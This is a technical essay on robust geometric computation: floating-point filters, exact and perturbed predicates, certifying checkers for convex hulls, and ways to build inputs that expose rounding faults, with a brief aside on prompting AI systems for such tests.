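*Fast Floating-Point Filters for Robust Predicates* (Bartels, Fisikopoulos and Weiser, 2022) distinguishes three main kinds of filter. A static filter uses one error bound for all inputs, computed in advance from the largest allowed coordinates. A semi-static filter, such as Shewchuk's stage A, adjusts the bound to the input. A dynamic filter uses *interval arithmetic*, in which each operation returns a lower and an upper limit instead of one number. It is the slowest of the three but leaves the fewest signs undecided. On the three-digit machine, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up gives an orientation value between −20 and 40. This interval contains zero, so here too the program has to continue.

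Shewchuk timed his code on a 225 MHz workstation. The obvious formula took 0.15 microseconds, stage A took 0.28 and the full exact calculation took 8.35, more than fifty times as long as the formula. But the exact stages rarely run. He built Delaunay triangulations of a million points. In one, the points lay on a tilted grid, so many were nearly collinear. Stage A settled 9,318,610 of its orientation tests, stage B 121,081, stage C 118 and stage D 3. For random points, no test went past stage A.

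In two dimensions, whole programs ran about 8% slower on random points and up to 30% slower on difficult ones. In three dimensions, they ran about 35% slower on random points and took eleven times as long on points close to a sphere. On a tilted three-dimensional grid, the robust program finished in 108.5 seconds, while the ordinary one went into an infinite loop. Bartels and colleagues have since written a C++ framework that generates filters for any predicate that is the sign of a polynomial. It was faster than established libraries in all their benchmarks.

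Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave an orientation test in the plane unfiltered. Ready-made versions also exist in other languages, such as the Rust port *robust*, documented on Docs.rs. A reviewer can look for a call to such a library, a conversion to integers or fractions, or a filter with these constants.

### Points that the program constructs

An orientation test on input points has a fixed size, but constructed points can need more and more digits. Write each of two lines as Ax + By = C. For a line through two points with b-bit coordinates, A and B have about b bits and C has about 2b. The lines meet at

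x = (C₁B₂ − C₂B₁) / (A₁B₂ − A₂B₁),

which has about 3b bits in the numerator and 2b in the denominator. If the program then draws lines through such points and intersects those, the numerators grow to about 11b bits, and after another round to about 43b. The three inward steps of Hoffmann's pentagon experiment are exactly this calculation. For 31-bit coordinates, it could produce numerators of more than 1300 bits, unless common factors cancel.

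Rational numbers can store all these points exactly, but they take increasing amounts of memory and time. Even a square rotated by 45 degrees, however, can have irrational corners (Shewchuk, 2013, *Lecture Notes on Geometric Robustness*). The C++ library LEDA has a number type for such corners, which stores the formula for a number and calculates as many digits as a comparison needs. To recognise zero, it uses a *separation bound*, a positive number such that the formula's value is either zero or at least that far from zero. An approximation with an error of less than half the bound is then enough to tell whether the value is zero. Yap lists as an open question whether any general procedure can always recognise when a formula with sines or exponentials equals zero.

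Interval arithmetic reduces the computation needed for exact constructions. The program stores an interval and a formula for each new coordinate, and evaluates the formula exactly only if a later predicate needs it. The program may also be able to avoid the construction. Edelsbrunner and Mücke (1990) note in *Simulation of Simplicity* that an intermediate result can consist of pointers to the objects that define it. To test whether the crossing point of two segments lies to the left of a third line, the program then evaluates a larger polynomial in the original coordinates and never rounds the crossing point.

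Most programs eventually have to write out ordinary numbers, however. Rounding each crossing point separately to the nearest grid point can make segments cross that did not cross before. *Snap rounding* prevents this. It marks every grid cell that contains an endpoint or a crossing, then replaces each segment with a chain of shorter ones through the centres of the marked cells it passes through. Segments may merge, but they don't pass through each other. The idea goes back to Greene and Yao, who in 1986 bent segments so that they ran through grid points near their crossings. Yap recommends treating exact computation and rounding as separate tasks. Rounding can still be hard. Milenkovic and Nackman showed that rounding a set of disjoint polygons while preserving their combinatorial structure is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method.

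CGAL, a large C++ library built on exact geometric computation, lets the programmer choose whether constructed points are exact. One standard setting has exact predicates but rounds constructed points, while another keeps both exact. A program that uses the first setting can still get wrong answers when it tests crossing points it has computed.

### When the true answer is zero

Exact signs let a program detect when three points lie on one line, but a hull program also needs rules for whether a point in the middle of an edge counts as a corner, what to do with repeated points, and what to return if all the points lie on a line and no starting triangle exists.

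Edelsbrunner and Mücke give the example of testing whether a point lies inside a polygon. The program draws a horizontal ray from the point to the right and counts the edges it crosses. If the count is odd, the point is inside. However, the ray may pass through a corner or run along an edge, and in either case the polygon's boundary may cross to the other side of the ray or turn back. The program therefore has four degenerate cases to handle in addition to the two ordinary ones, and several plausible ways of handling them are wrong.

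A careful programmer can often find a short rule that covers all the special cases. Here, the program can count an edge that meets the ray only if one endpoint is above the ray and the other is on or below it. In effect, this treats every corner on the ray as slightly below it.

Simulation of Simplicity turns this trick into a general method, *symbolic perturbation*. It adds a different tiny amount to every coordinate, so that no coincidences remain. The program never chooses actual numbers for these amounts. They are powers of a symbol t that stands for a positive number as small as necessary, and their exponents are so far apart that the program can always tell which term is the largest. For three points numbered i < j < k in the input list, the orientation test becomes the sign of the first nonzero value in this list:

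1. the ordinary orientation value of i, j, k
2. xk − xj
3. yj − yk
4. xi − xk
5. +1

If a call lists the points in another order, the program sorts them and reverses the sign once for each swap. The result is never zero, even for three copies of one point, and all the answers are consistent with a single slightly shifted set of points. The exponents must be chosen carefully, because Edelsbrunner and Mücke show that a simpler sequence of powers still gives zero when all three points coincide at the origin. The method also needs exact arithmetic, because the program must establish that the first value is exactly zero before it moves to the next.

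Perturbation gives the right answer for the shifted points, which may not be the answer the user wanted. Suppose a triangle has corners A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (1, 5), and M = (1, 0) is the midpoint of the bottom edge. If the input begins M, A, B, the perturbation puts M to the left of the line from A to B, and the hull has three corners. If the input begins A, M, B, the perturbation puts M to the right, and the hull has four. A program whose specification excludes points in the middle of an edge would then have to remove M.

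Yap reports the objections of Burnikel, Mehlhorn and Schirra, who argue that this clean-up can be substantial, that perturbation can slow a program down by any amount, and that handling the special cases directly is not hard. Yap thinks that extreme slowdowns are too rare to matter and that special cases are rarely easy to handle. The number of special cases grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. For convex hulls in the plane, handling them explicitly seems better, because there are few of them and a reader can compare each with the specification. In three dimensions, perturbation may well be better.

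### How a correct method goes wrong in code

In exact arithmetic, the correction y in error-free addition is always zero, because b′ equals b and a′ equals a. Some compilers have a "fast math" option that lets them simplify floating-point code as if the arithmetic were exact. The compiler can then delete the correction, even though the source code still looks correct.

Some machines store intermediate results in a longer format, which can also break the exact routines, according to a comment in Shewchuk's code. A Python port in the package stompy omits the processor settings that the original needs on such machines, with the comment "hope that isn't necessary .... probably wrong about that". Most current processors round each operation to a double, so the omission is often harmless, but the code alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

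Many processors also have a *fused multiply-add* instruction, which computes ab + c with a single rounding. This is usually more accurate, but it breaks the symmetry between L and R. Suppose p = (0, 0) and both q and r are (1.23, 4.56). L and R are then the same product, 5.6088, which the three-digit machine rounds to 5.61, so the ordinary formula gives zero. With a fused instruction, the machine rounds R but not L and gets 5.6088 − 5.61 = −0.0012, which indicates a right turn even though q and r are the same point.

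Bartels and colleagues found a similar error with doubles. They tested a point that lies inside one triangle and outside another, very close to the edge the two share. They compiled the same source code with the same compiler for two processor types. With fused instructions, the program placed the point outside both triangles but inside the region they form together. Without fused instructions, it reported that the point touched both triangles.

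Very large or very small coordinates can also produce wrong results. For the points (2⁻⁸⁰¹, 2⁻⁸⁰¹), (2⁻⁸⁰⁰, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰) and (2⁻⁸⁰¹, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰), the product that decides the sign is too small for a double and becomes zero (*underflow*), so the three corners of a triangle appear to lie on a line. With coordinates of 2⁸⁰⁰, the products can exceed the largest double and become infinite (*overflow*), and subtracting one infinity from another gives the special value "not a number". This value is not greater than, less than or equal to zero, so all three tests are false and the program takes whichever branch comes last.

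Shewchuk states that his paper does not address overflow or underflow, and his filter can accept a wrong sign after an underflow. If a specification allows every finite double as input, his code therefore does not guarantee correct results, but exact arithmetic with fractions does. The filters by Bartels and colleagues can also cover the full range, but the version that does so never confirms a zero, so exactly collinear points always need a further step.

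A robust predicate can also receive points that the program has already rounded. The line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) crosses the vertical line x = 1 at a height of 1/3. The nearest double is slightly smaller, so an exact orientation test correctly reports that the stored point lies to the right of the sloping line. The obvious formula multiplies the stored height by 3, rounds the result to 1 and reports that the point is on the line, as the programmer intended. Adding a robust predicate makes this program behave worse, because the error comes from constructing the point. Rotating or shifting the input before testing it causes the same problem. A reviewer who finds a call to a robust library should therefore check where its arguments come from.

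### Algorithms that tolerate wrong signs

Some researchers prefer to keep fast, rounded arithmetic and design algorithms that work despite its errors. They have a reasonable case, since measured coordinates are inexact anyway and most users would accept a hull that is off by a billionth of a millimetre.

In his lecture notes, Shewchuk adopts Fortune's definitions, under which an algorithm is *robust* if it is correct in exact arithmetic and its rounded output is always right for some altered version of the input, and *stable* if the alteration is small. Fortune found a planar hull algorithm whose output is exactly right for points moved by a relative amount on the scale of u. Koopman and Scholz proved an error bound of this kind for Quickhull. Barber's version of Quickhull gives every face a thickness that covers its uncertainty, so the result is certain to contain the true hull. Sugihara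 and Iri instead chose a combinatorial property that the output must have, such as being a graph that can be drawn without crossings, and wrote algorithms that preserve it regardless of rounding error.

These successes have come one algorithm at a time. A general recipe would be to skip any test whose answer follows from earlier ones, so that the program never contradicts itself. But for some problems, such as working out how a set of lines divides the plane, checking whether an answer follows seems to require solving NP-hard problems. Exact arithmetic does not require this. Combining operations is also difficult. Hoffmann, Hopcroft and Karasick could intersect two polygons consistently, but with three polygons the result depended on which two they intersected first. Segal used thickened objects and reported that a cube shrank to a single point after eleven rounds of copying, rotating and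 merging.

Shewchuk's triangulation program once crashed because of a single wrong sign. It had correctly found that a point b lay below one line and above another, which implied that a point a was outside a certain circle, but the circle test used rounded arithmetic and put a inside. He concludes that a program may need exact arithmetic even when nobody needs exact results, because its decisions must be consistent for it to produce any output. He also says that exact arithmetic is easy to add to an existing algorithm.

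This argument is a reason to use exact predicates for a planar hull of stored doubles, and they are short, fast enough and available in libraries. But a well-designed tolerant program may leave out a corner that sticks out by 10⁻¹⁵ and still output exactly what its documentation promises. If the task doesn't state how much error is allowed, a test that accepts only the exact hull would fail this program along with the program that loses a corner 8 units away.

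## Stating what is correct and checking it

Before running any program, a tester has to decide several things, including how much error to allow. It is harder to say which outputs are correct for some problems than for others.

### Choosing a problem

A problem is suitable if the tester can afford to compute the exact answer, if the output consists of discrete choices and not rounded numbers, and if a short program can check it. Five common problems compare as follows:

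| Problem | What the exact answer takes | Output | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Orientation tests on input points | A list of input points | Short |
| Do two segments cross? | Orientation tests on input points | Yes or no | Has to solve the problem again |
| Is a point inside a polygon? | Orientation tests on input points | Inside, outside or on the boundary | Has to solve the problem again |
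| Difference of two polygons | Fractions for every new corner | New coordinates, holes, separate pieces | Long |
| Delaunay triangulation | Orientation tests and circle tests | Triangles on input points, sometimes with several valid choices | Fairly short |

None of them is too slow for a test, although Fortune, in *ACM/NSF Strategic Directions in Computing Research*, calls performance an obvious concern with exact predicates. Hert and Mehlhorn, in *Implementing Geometric Algorithms*, report that a Delaunay program with exact predicates and no floating-point filter took 33.2 seconds for 10,000 random points. The hull failures described earlier need between four and nine points, so even unfiltered exact arithmetic is fast enough to test for them.

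Operations that combine polygons are tempting as tests because commercial software has failed at them. Hert and Mehlhorn took a regular polygon with n sides, rotated a copy slightly about its centre, and tried to compute the union with several systems. The right answer has 4n corners, because all 2n original corners stick out and the outlines cross 2n times. MicroStation 95 gave a wrong answer for 100 sides and a rotation of 0.005 degrees. Rhino3D crashed on 400 sides and 0.01 degrees. ACIS, a component that CAD programs use for solid shapes, handled 1000 sides at 10⁻⁵ degrees but reported at 10⁻⁶ degrees that the problem was too difficult. The exact libraries CGAL and LEDA handled 20,000 sides at about 10⁻⁶ degrees in 141 seconds. These are old versions of the products, but the task is clearly demanding.

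The crossing points are constructions, which often miss the lines that define them. Hert and Mehlhorn drew lines through random points with whole-number coordinates up to 10,000, computed where two lines cross, and checked whether the result lay on the first line. Only 33,178 of 100,000 trials passed with floating-point numbers, even though parallel lines counted as a pass, while all of them passed with exact numbers. A checker for polygon difference therefore can't require each new corner to lie on the edges that produced it. The tester would have to specify how far a corner may move and whether edges may cross as a result.

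The yes-or-no problems are the easiest to specify, but a program that guesses will often be right, and a bare yes or no contains nothing for a checker to examine.

A Delaunay triangulation makes a good second test, and its checker can be short. *Geometry Algorithms*, a chapter of the book on LEDA, proves that any triangulation that is not Delaunay has two neighbouring triangles where the circle through the corners of one contains the far corner of the other. So once the checker has established that the triangles form a triangulation, it only has to compare neighbours.

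The convex hull seems to be the best first test. A handful of points can make the code crash, hang, return obvious nonsense or fail silently, and there is only one correct answer apart from the choice of starting corner.

### Fragile calculations without a discrete answer

Rounding also ruins the results of purely numerical programs, and a tester could use those instead of geometric ones. The *variance* of a list of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. A common formula subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. For 100,000,001, 100,000,002 and 100,000,003 the variance is 2/3, but in doubles the formula gives 0, because both terms come out as 10,000,000,400,000,004. A program that subtracts the mean from each number before squaring and averaging gets 2/3 to about sixteen digits.

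The quadratic formula has a similar weakness. The smaller root of x² − 100,000,000x + 1 = 0 is almost exactly 10⁻⁸, but the formula returns about 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which is 25% too small.

These are reasonable tests of numerical care. But no double-precision number exactly equals 2/3, so the tester must choose an error bound, and one bound won't suit all inputs. The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has a double root at 1. Reducing the constant term by 10⁻¹⁶ moves the roots to 1 ± 10⁻⁸, so a change in the sixteenth decimal place of the input changes the eighth decimal place of the answer. An error of 10⁻⁸ may therefore be excusable for this equation but far too large for another.

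Checking an answer by substituting it back into the problem can also mislead. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = y = 1. The values x = 2 and y = 0 satisfy both equations to within 0.0001, although each value is off by 1.

A rigorous error bound is sometimes easy to get. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives one for square roots. If a program returns x₀ as the root of a, its error is exactly |a − x₀²| / (√a + x₀). When a is at least 1, replacing √a with 1 cannot make this smaller, so the error is at most |a − x₀²| / (1 + x₀). With a = 2.5 and x₀ = 1.58, the bound is 0.0036 / 2.58, or less than 0.0015. The check does not require the true root. Someone still has to decide whether an error of 0.0015 is acceptable, whereas a list of hull corners is either right or wrong once the specification is complete.

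### Writing the specification

A workable specification for the convex hull might read as follows. The input is a non-empty list of points whose coordinates are finite doubles. The program returns every corner of the hull exactly once, in counterclockwise order, starting from any corner. If all the points lie on one line, it returns the two end points, and if they all coincide, it returns that one point.

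Each clause prevents a dispute about the verdict. The first settles whether the stored doubles count as exact. A test needs a definite answer, so it should adopt the usual convention that they do. Hoffmann argued that the numerical data in a geometric program usually are not exact and that the algorithm has to allow for this, which is right for measurements. The tester must also check how the points reach the program. The points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.3) and (1, 3) from the earlier example lie on one line as decimals but not as doubles. With (0, 3) added, the hull has three corners if the coordinates are decimals and four if they are doubles. In Python, `Fraction("0.1")` gives the decimal and `Fraction(0.1)` gives the stored double, so adding or omitting the quotation marks in the reference solution can reverse the verdict.

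The second is how to treat points in the middle of an edge. *Geometry Algorithms* calls a point *extreme* if some half-plane contains all the points and has only this one on its boundary line. If other points may share the line, the point is *weakly extreme*. A point in the middle of an edge is weakly extreme but not extreme. Both definitions are sensible and people use both, so if the prompt doesn't specify one, some good programs will fail the tests.

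The specification also needs a sentence on special inputs. The LEDA developers admit that they made mistakes with such inputs, even though they wrote their correctness proofs alongside the code. They sometimes tested for a positive orientation where they needed a non-negative one, and at one stage they assumed that every set of points contains three that are not on a line.

Comparing the output with a stored list is risky because several outputs may be valid. LEDA lists hull corners clockwise, and the program by Kettner and colleagues lists them counterclockwise. Two correct programs that list corners in the same direction may still start at different ones. For a Delaunay triangulation of a square, either diagonal is correct. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by asking for the *Delaunay diagram*, which is unique because it leaves out such arbitrary edges, or by using a checker that accepts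 any valid triangulation.

The wording of the prompt matters most when the test is meant to evaluate an AI system. A bare request for a function that returns the convex hull of a list of points measures what the system does by default. Adding that the result must be exact for all finite doubles measures whether it can meet a stated requirement. A prompt that also names the remedy, exact predicates, tests little more than whether the system can write them. Few users would think to mention rounding, so the bare request produces code closer to what people receive. It is also a less fair test, because it doesn't specify how much error is acceptable. Running both of the first two prompts seems worth the extra work, because if programs fail only under the bare request, the system can write exact code but doesn't unless asked.

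### A checker for the convex hull

The checker receives the input points and the returned list. It does all its arithmetic in fractions and rejects the list at the first failed step:

1. Every returned point is one of the input points, and none appears twice.
2. If the list has only one or two points, every input point equals that point or lies on the segment between the two. The checker then accepts and stops. It rejects an empty list.
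3. Every three consecutive corners make a left turn, including those that span the end and the start of the list.
4. The outline goes round only once.
5. Every input point lies on or to the left of every edge.

Step 3 looks as if it should guarantee a convex polygon, but it doesn't. Draw a five-pointed star in one stroke through the points below, in this order:

| Corner | Orientation value at the corner | Direction of the next edge |
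|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | +20 | 248° |
| (−2, −2) | +19 | 31° |
| (3, 1) | +18 | 180° |
| (−3, 1) | +18 | 329° |
| (2, −2) | +19 | 112° |

All five values are positive, so the pen turns left at every corner. All five points are also corners of the true hull, so the star passes step 1, and only the order is wrong. The turns of a convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, but the star's add up to 720 because its outline winds round the centre twice.

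*Geometry Algorithms* proves that an outline is convex, apart from possible points in the middle of edges, exactly when its edge directions increase all the way round with a single drop back to the start. The checker can therefore count how often a direction is smaller than the one before it. A convex polygon has one such drop, while the star has two, from 248° to 31° and from 329° to 112°. The program can compare two directions without computing angles, by checking which half of the circle each is in and, if both are in the same half, the sign of an expression like the orientation formula.

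Step 5 is still necessary. The nine-point polygon that lost its corner near (0.5, 0.5) passes all the earlier steps, and step 5 rejects it because the missing point lies to the right of an edge. The LEDA chapter's timing experiments checked only the turns, and the chapter calls this check partial because it doesn't confirm that the input points lie inside the polygon.

Step 5 would also reject the star, since (−3, 1) lies to the right of the edge from (0, 3) to (−2, −2). Steps 1, 3 and 5 together make step 4 unnecessary. If all the points lie on or to the left of an edge, that edge is part of the hull's boundary. The left turns ensure that every returned point is a corner of the hull, so the outline follows the hull, and with no repeated points it can go round only once.

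Step 4 is worth keeping because it allows a faster check. Comparing each of a million points with each of a thousand edges takes a billion orientation tests. Once steps 3 and 4 show that the polygon is convex, the checker can find the edges above and below each point by binary search on the x-coordinates, and then needs only about two orientation tests per point. For inputs of a few hundred points, the slow version is better because it is shorter.

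### A wrong polygon that a careless checker accepts

Kettner and colleagues give a four-point example of Failure A2, in which the program adds a false corner. Points p1, p2 and p3 are near (27.6, −21.9), (83.4, 15.5) and (4, 4), and p4, near (73.4, 8.9), lies just inside the edge from p1 to p2. The true hull is the triangle, but the program returns p1, p4, p2, p3. In exact arithmetic, the corners have these orientation values:

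| Corner | Orientation value |
|---|---|
| p1 | +1911.5 |
| p4 | −2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| p2 | +415.5 |
| p3 | +2327.0 |

The outline turns right at p4, so step 3 rejects it.

A checker that used doubles and the obvious formula would accept the incorrect hull. The hull program went wrong when it computed the orientation of p1, p2, p4 and got a negative number. The checker computes the orientation of p1, p4, p2, so the formula subtracts the same two rounded products in the opposite order. The result is exactly the negative of the program's wrong value. It is positive, which means a left turn, so the check passes.

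### What a tolerance does to the verdict

Comparing the area of the returned polygon with the true area, as many testers would, misses the dent at any practical tolerance. The true triangle here has an area of about 1163.5, and the dent removes about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Neighbouring doubles near 1163.5 are 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so the dent is far too small to show up reliably in the computed area. A dent of this kind led to the large notch in the six-point example, so a tester who wants to find the fault early needs a different check.

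A tolerance can also reject correct output. The points (0, 0), (10⁻⁶, 0) and (0, 10⁻⁶) form a triangle with an orientation value of 10⁻¹². A checker that treats everything below 10⁻¹⁰ as zero treats the points as collinear and rejects the correct answer, which has three corners. Large coordinates cause a different problem, for example in a square with sides of length 1 whose lower left corner is (10⁹, 10⁹). The usual area formula adds up x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ over the edges. The products are near 10¹⁸, where doubles are 128 apart, so the four terms come out as −10⁹, 10⁹, 10⁹ and −10⁹. The computed area is 0, and a checker that expects 1 rejects the correct square.

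Some tasks should allow for error, as the proven bounds for Quickhull show. For these tasks, the specification should state the tolerance, and the checker should measure the error exactly. It is not enough to require that every input point lie within a small distance of the returned polygon. The polygon with the 12% notch meets that requirement with zero error, because all six input points lie on its outline.

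For hulls, it is better to keep the exact verdict and separately record the share of the true area that is missing, computed in fractions. That share is about 9% for the lost corner, 12% for the notch and 10⁻¹⁷ for the dent. A program that is tolerant by design would still fail, but its tiny missing share would distinguish it from the other programs that fail.

### Reference programs and majority votes

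The tester could also write an exact hull program and compare outputs, after rotating both lists so that they start at the same corner. This works whenever the answer is unique, and it is the only simple option for the yes-or-no problems. But the reference program has to handle every special case correctly, so it makes sense to run the checker on its output too. If the checker rejects that output, either the checker or the reference program contains a mistake, and the tester learns this before blaming the code being tested.

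It takes less work to collect several programs from different authors and trust the answer that most of them give. If each fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given programs will fail together on only one in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and many of the conditions were geometric. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

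Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference with exact numbers, but can change the answer with rounded ones.

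The case against voting is even stronger for hull programs. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes by chance, but everyone who writes the obvious orientation formula gets the same rounding errors. This is why the careless checker agreed with the wrong polygon, and the materials-science program that voted among three versions of one formula had the same weakness. Programs from a single AI model probably have even more in common, though this is an inference and not a finding of the 1986 experiment. Agreement between programs on a hard input therefore proves very little, although disagreement still proves that at least one is wrong.

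### Programs that justify their answers

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started a theory of *program checking*. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, the checker tests a program on one input and may run it on others as well. It accepts with high probability if the program is right on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being tested. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may do either. Later work used the same idea to repair programs. Suppose a function adds most pairs of numbers correctly but fails on a few. To add x and y, one can choose a random r, use the function to add r to x and −r to y, and then use it again to add the two results. The function isn't run on the original pair, so it will probably give the right sum even if it fails on that pair.

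A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a *witness*, extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. Suppose a program has to determine whether a system of linear equations has a solution. If the answer is yes, the witness is the solution itself. For x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 3, the answer is no, and the witness is the pair of multipliers 2 and −1. Twice the first equation minus the second gives 0 = −1, so no solution can exist. A user can follow this without knowing how the program found the multipliers, or why such multipliers exist for every unsolvable system.

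McConnell and colleagues trace the idea's role in software to a bug. In 1991, LEDA gained a program that decides whether a network of points and connecting lines is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn with no lines crossing. The algorithm was well known and proved correct, and the developers tested the program on a small number of networks. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without any crossings. The developers took a few days to find the mistake. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form that the user can easily check. For a planar network, the new version returned a layout with no crossings. For a non-planar network, it identified one of two forbidden patterns, at least one of which is always present.

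Geometry followed soon afterwards. The LEDA developers had written a hull program for any number of dimensions. Its output looked right in the plane and, a few hours later, in space. They then tried seven dimensions. The program finished and announced a result, and they had no means of telling whether it was correct. This led to Mehlhorn, Näher and colleagues (1999), in *Checking geometric programs or verification of geometric structures*, and to a convexity test for three or more dimensions with three parts:

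- The surface bends the right way wherever two neighbouring faces meet.
- The average of all the corners lies on the inner side of every face.
- A ray from that average point through the middle of any one face hits no other face.

The last part excludes surfaces that wind around twice, as the star does in the plane. Testing a single ray is enough to check this. Hert and Mehlhorn report that adding checks to all but the lowest layer of the hull program increased its running time by at most 10%.

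This test doesn't show that all the input points lie inside the surface, but the program can return a witness to prove it. In the plane, the witness for each remaining point could be three corners of the hull whose triangle contains the point. Three orientation tests then confirm that it does, however many corners the hull has. Programs under test won't return witnesses unless the prompt asks for them, and asking would change the task and hint that correctness is being tested. For small inputs, the slow containment check is better because it doesn't need witnesses.

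As Hert and Mehlhorn point out, either kind of checker lets the tester use inputs whose answers nobody has worked out. A unit test with a hard-coded answer doesn't allow this. When a checker accepts an output, the program is correct on that input but may still fail on others.

### Who checks the checker

A checker's verdict is reliable only if the checker itself is correct. The pragmatic answer, according to McConnell and colleagues, is to make the checker so short and simple that any programmer can get it right. In LEDA, the planarity program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. A program that optimally pairs up the points of a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. McConnell and colleagues also say that the user should be able to understand why a valid witness proves the answer. The planar hull checker meets this standard, since its proof takes one paragraph.

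Even a short checker can be wrong, so the tester should try it on outputs known to be bad. For the hull, these include the star, the dented polygon, the polygon without its distant corner, the correct corners in clockwise order, a list with one corner repeated and an empty list. The checker should reject all of them and accept the correct hull whichever corner the list starts from.

The checker must also keep its own copy of the input. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program can alter the data it receives, deliberately or not. Many hull programs sort the points or delete some of them. If a program wrongly deletes a corner from the shared list and the checker then reads that list, the checker can't detect that the corner is missing. Step 1 also needs the original points, just as a checker for sorting needs the original list to confirm that the sorted list still contains its elements.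 Some wrong hull programs never return, so the tester has to run them under a time limit and count a timeout as a failure.

For more certainty, someone can prove the checker correct with the help of a computer. This is easier than proving the program it checks correct, because the checker is simpler, usually does less work, and can be written in a language better suited to proofs. The proof would not cover the specification, so a person still has to read the few sentences that define a correct hull and decide whether they describe what the user wanted.

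## Building inputs that expose the fault

Besides a specification and a checker, the tester needs inputs. Random points are the easiest to generate, but they almost never lie close enough to one line for rounding to affect the result.

### The odds against random points

For three points drawn at random from the unit square, the orientation formula can give a wrong sign only if the true value is no larger in magnitude than the rounding error. The filter bound given earlier limits that error to about 3u × S, where u is 2⁻⁵³ and S is the combined size of the two products. Each product is at most 1, so S is at most 2 and the error is at most about 6u, or 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

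The orientation value is twice the triangle's area, with a sign. MathWorld's *Square Triangle Picking* gives the probability density of the area, which approaches 12 as the area goes to zero. For small t, the chance that the area is below t/2 is therefore about 12 × t/2 = 6t. With t = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one triple in 250 trillion. The true chance is smaller, because S is usually well below 2.

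A computer checking a hundred million triples per second would need about a month to find one in doubt. A test suite of 10,000 random inputs with 100 points each contains about 1.6 billion triples, so the chance that any of them is in doubt is at most about six in a million. Even then, the test exposes the fault only if the program evaluates that triple, gets the wrong result and produces a wrong hull because of it. A coding agent that tests its own program on random points faces the same odds.

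Devillers and Preparata (2018), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Power of Arithmetic Filters*, found a similar figure for a slightly different case. With one point fixed at the origin and the other two drawn from a square around it, the chance that the sign is in doubt is at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Their bound for the circle test used in Delaunay triangulation is much weaker. It grows with the square root of the error threshold V, and for V = 10⁻¹⁵ it allows about one doubtful case in seven million. Devillers, in *Further Results on Arithmetic Filters for Geometric Predicates*, later improved this to a bound that grows like V ln(1/V), which agrees better with simulations. In Shewchuk's run on a million random points, the first filter stage settled all 7,596,885 circle tests as well as the orientation tests.

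Devillers and Preparata point out that all such estimates depend on an assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The estimates apply to uniform random tests, not to survey data or architects' drawings.

The usual random functions also make the fault harder to expose. Python's `random.random()` returns multiples of 2⁻⁵³ between 0 and 1. The difference between two of these is also a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ and smaller than 1 in magnitude, so a double can store it exactly. As explained earlier, sign inversions can't occur when these differences are exact, so a tester who uses this function without rescaling the points will never see one.

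### Exact coincidences from a small grid

Exact coincidences are much easier to produce. Suppose the tester draws three points independently from a 10 by 10 grid of whole numbers. Of the million equally likely triples, 29,800 contain a repeated point and another 26,688 have three different points on one line. The true orientation value is therefore zero for 5.6% of triples, and an input of 20 points drawn this way contains about 64 such triples on average.

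Points on a grid of small whole numbers cause no rounding, because the obvious formula is exact for them. They test how the program handles points in the middle of an edge, repeated points and inputs with no starting triangle. A program that uses the obvious formula but has careful rules for ties can pass every grid test, while a program that has an exact predicate but mishandles ties can pass every near-degenerate test. The tester therefore needs separate generators for degenerate and near-degenerate inputs, and should report their results separately.

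A few degenerate inputs are worth writing by hand:

- one point repeated many times
- points on a horizontal, a vertical and a sloping line
- a square with extra points on every side, listed before the corners
- two copies of a point where one has the coordinate 0.0 and the other −0.0, which are equal as numbers but which some languages' collections treat as different

The twelve integer points at distance 5 from the origin, such as (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−4, 3), are a useful test input for a Delaunay program because they lie exactly on one circle. For polygon operations, useful test cases are edges that partly overlap, a corner of one polygon on an edge of the other, and a polygon subtracted from itself.

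### Scanning neighbouring doubles

Kettner and colleagues found near-degenerate inputs using pictures like the scan described earlier, in which q = (12, 12) and r = (24, 24) stay fixed while p moves through a 256 by 256 grid of neighbouring doubles near (0.5, 0.5). They coloured each position yellow if the computed value was zero, red if it was negative and blue if it was positive.

To locate wrong signs in this picture, let e = 2⁻⁵³, the spacing of doubles just above 0.5, and p = (0.5 + xe, 0.5 + ye). As x increases, the rounded value of 12 − px changes only near x = 8, 24, 40 and so on, and that of 24 − px only near x = 16, 48, 80 and so on. The same holds for y, so the picture consists of rectangles with sides mostly 8 or 16 steps long, and the computed sign is constant within each.

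The true sign is not. For these points, the exact orientation value simplifies to 12(py − px), which changes sign on the diagonal x = y. Any rectangle that the diagonal passes through must therefore contain wrong answers. One wrong answer just off the diagonal is at x = 47, y = 49:

| Quantity | Exact | Computed in doubles |
|---|---|---|
| qx − px | 11.5 − 47e | 11.5 − 48e |
| ry − py | 23.5 − 49e | 23.5 − 64e |
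| qy − py | 11.5 − 49e | 11.5 − 48e |
| rx − px | 23.5 − 47e | 23.5 − 32e |
| First product | | 270.25 − 1864e → 270.25 − 2048e |
| Second product | | 270.25 − 1496e → 270.25 − 1536e |
| Difference | +24e | −512e |

Near 270, neighbouring doubles are 512e apart, so the products round to adjacent values in the wrong order. The program reports a right turn where the points make a left turn.

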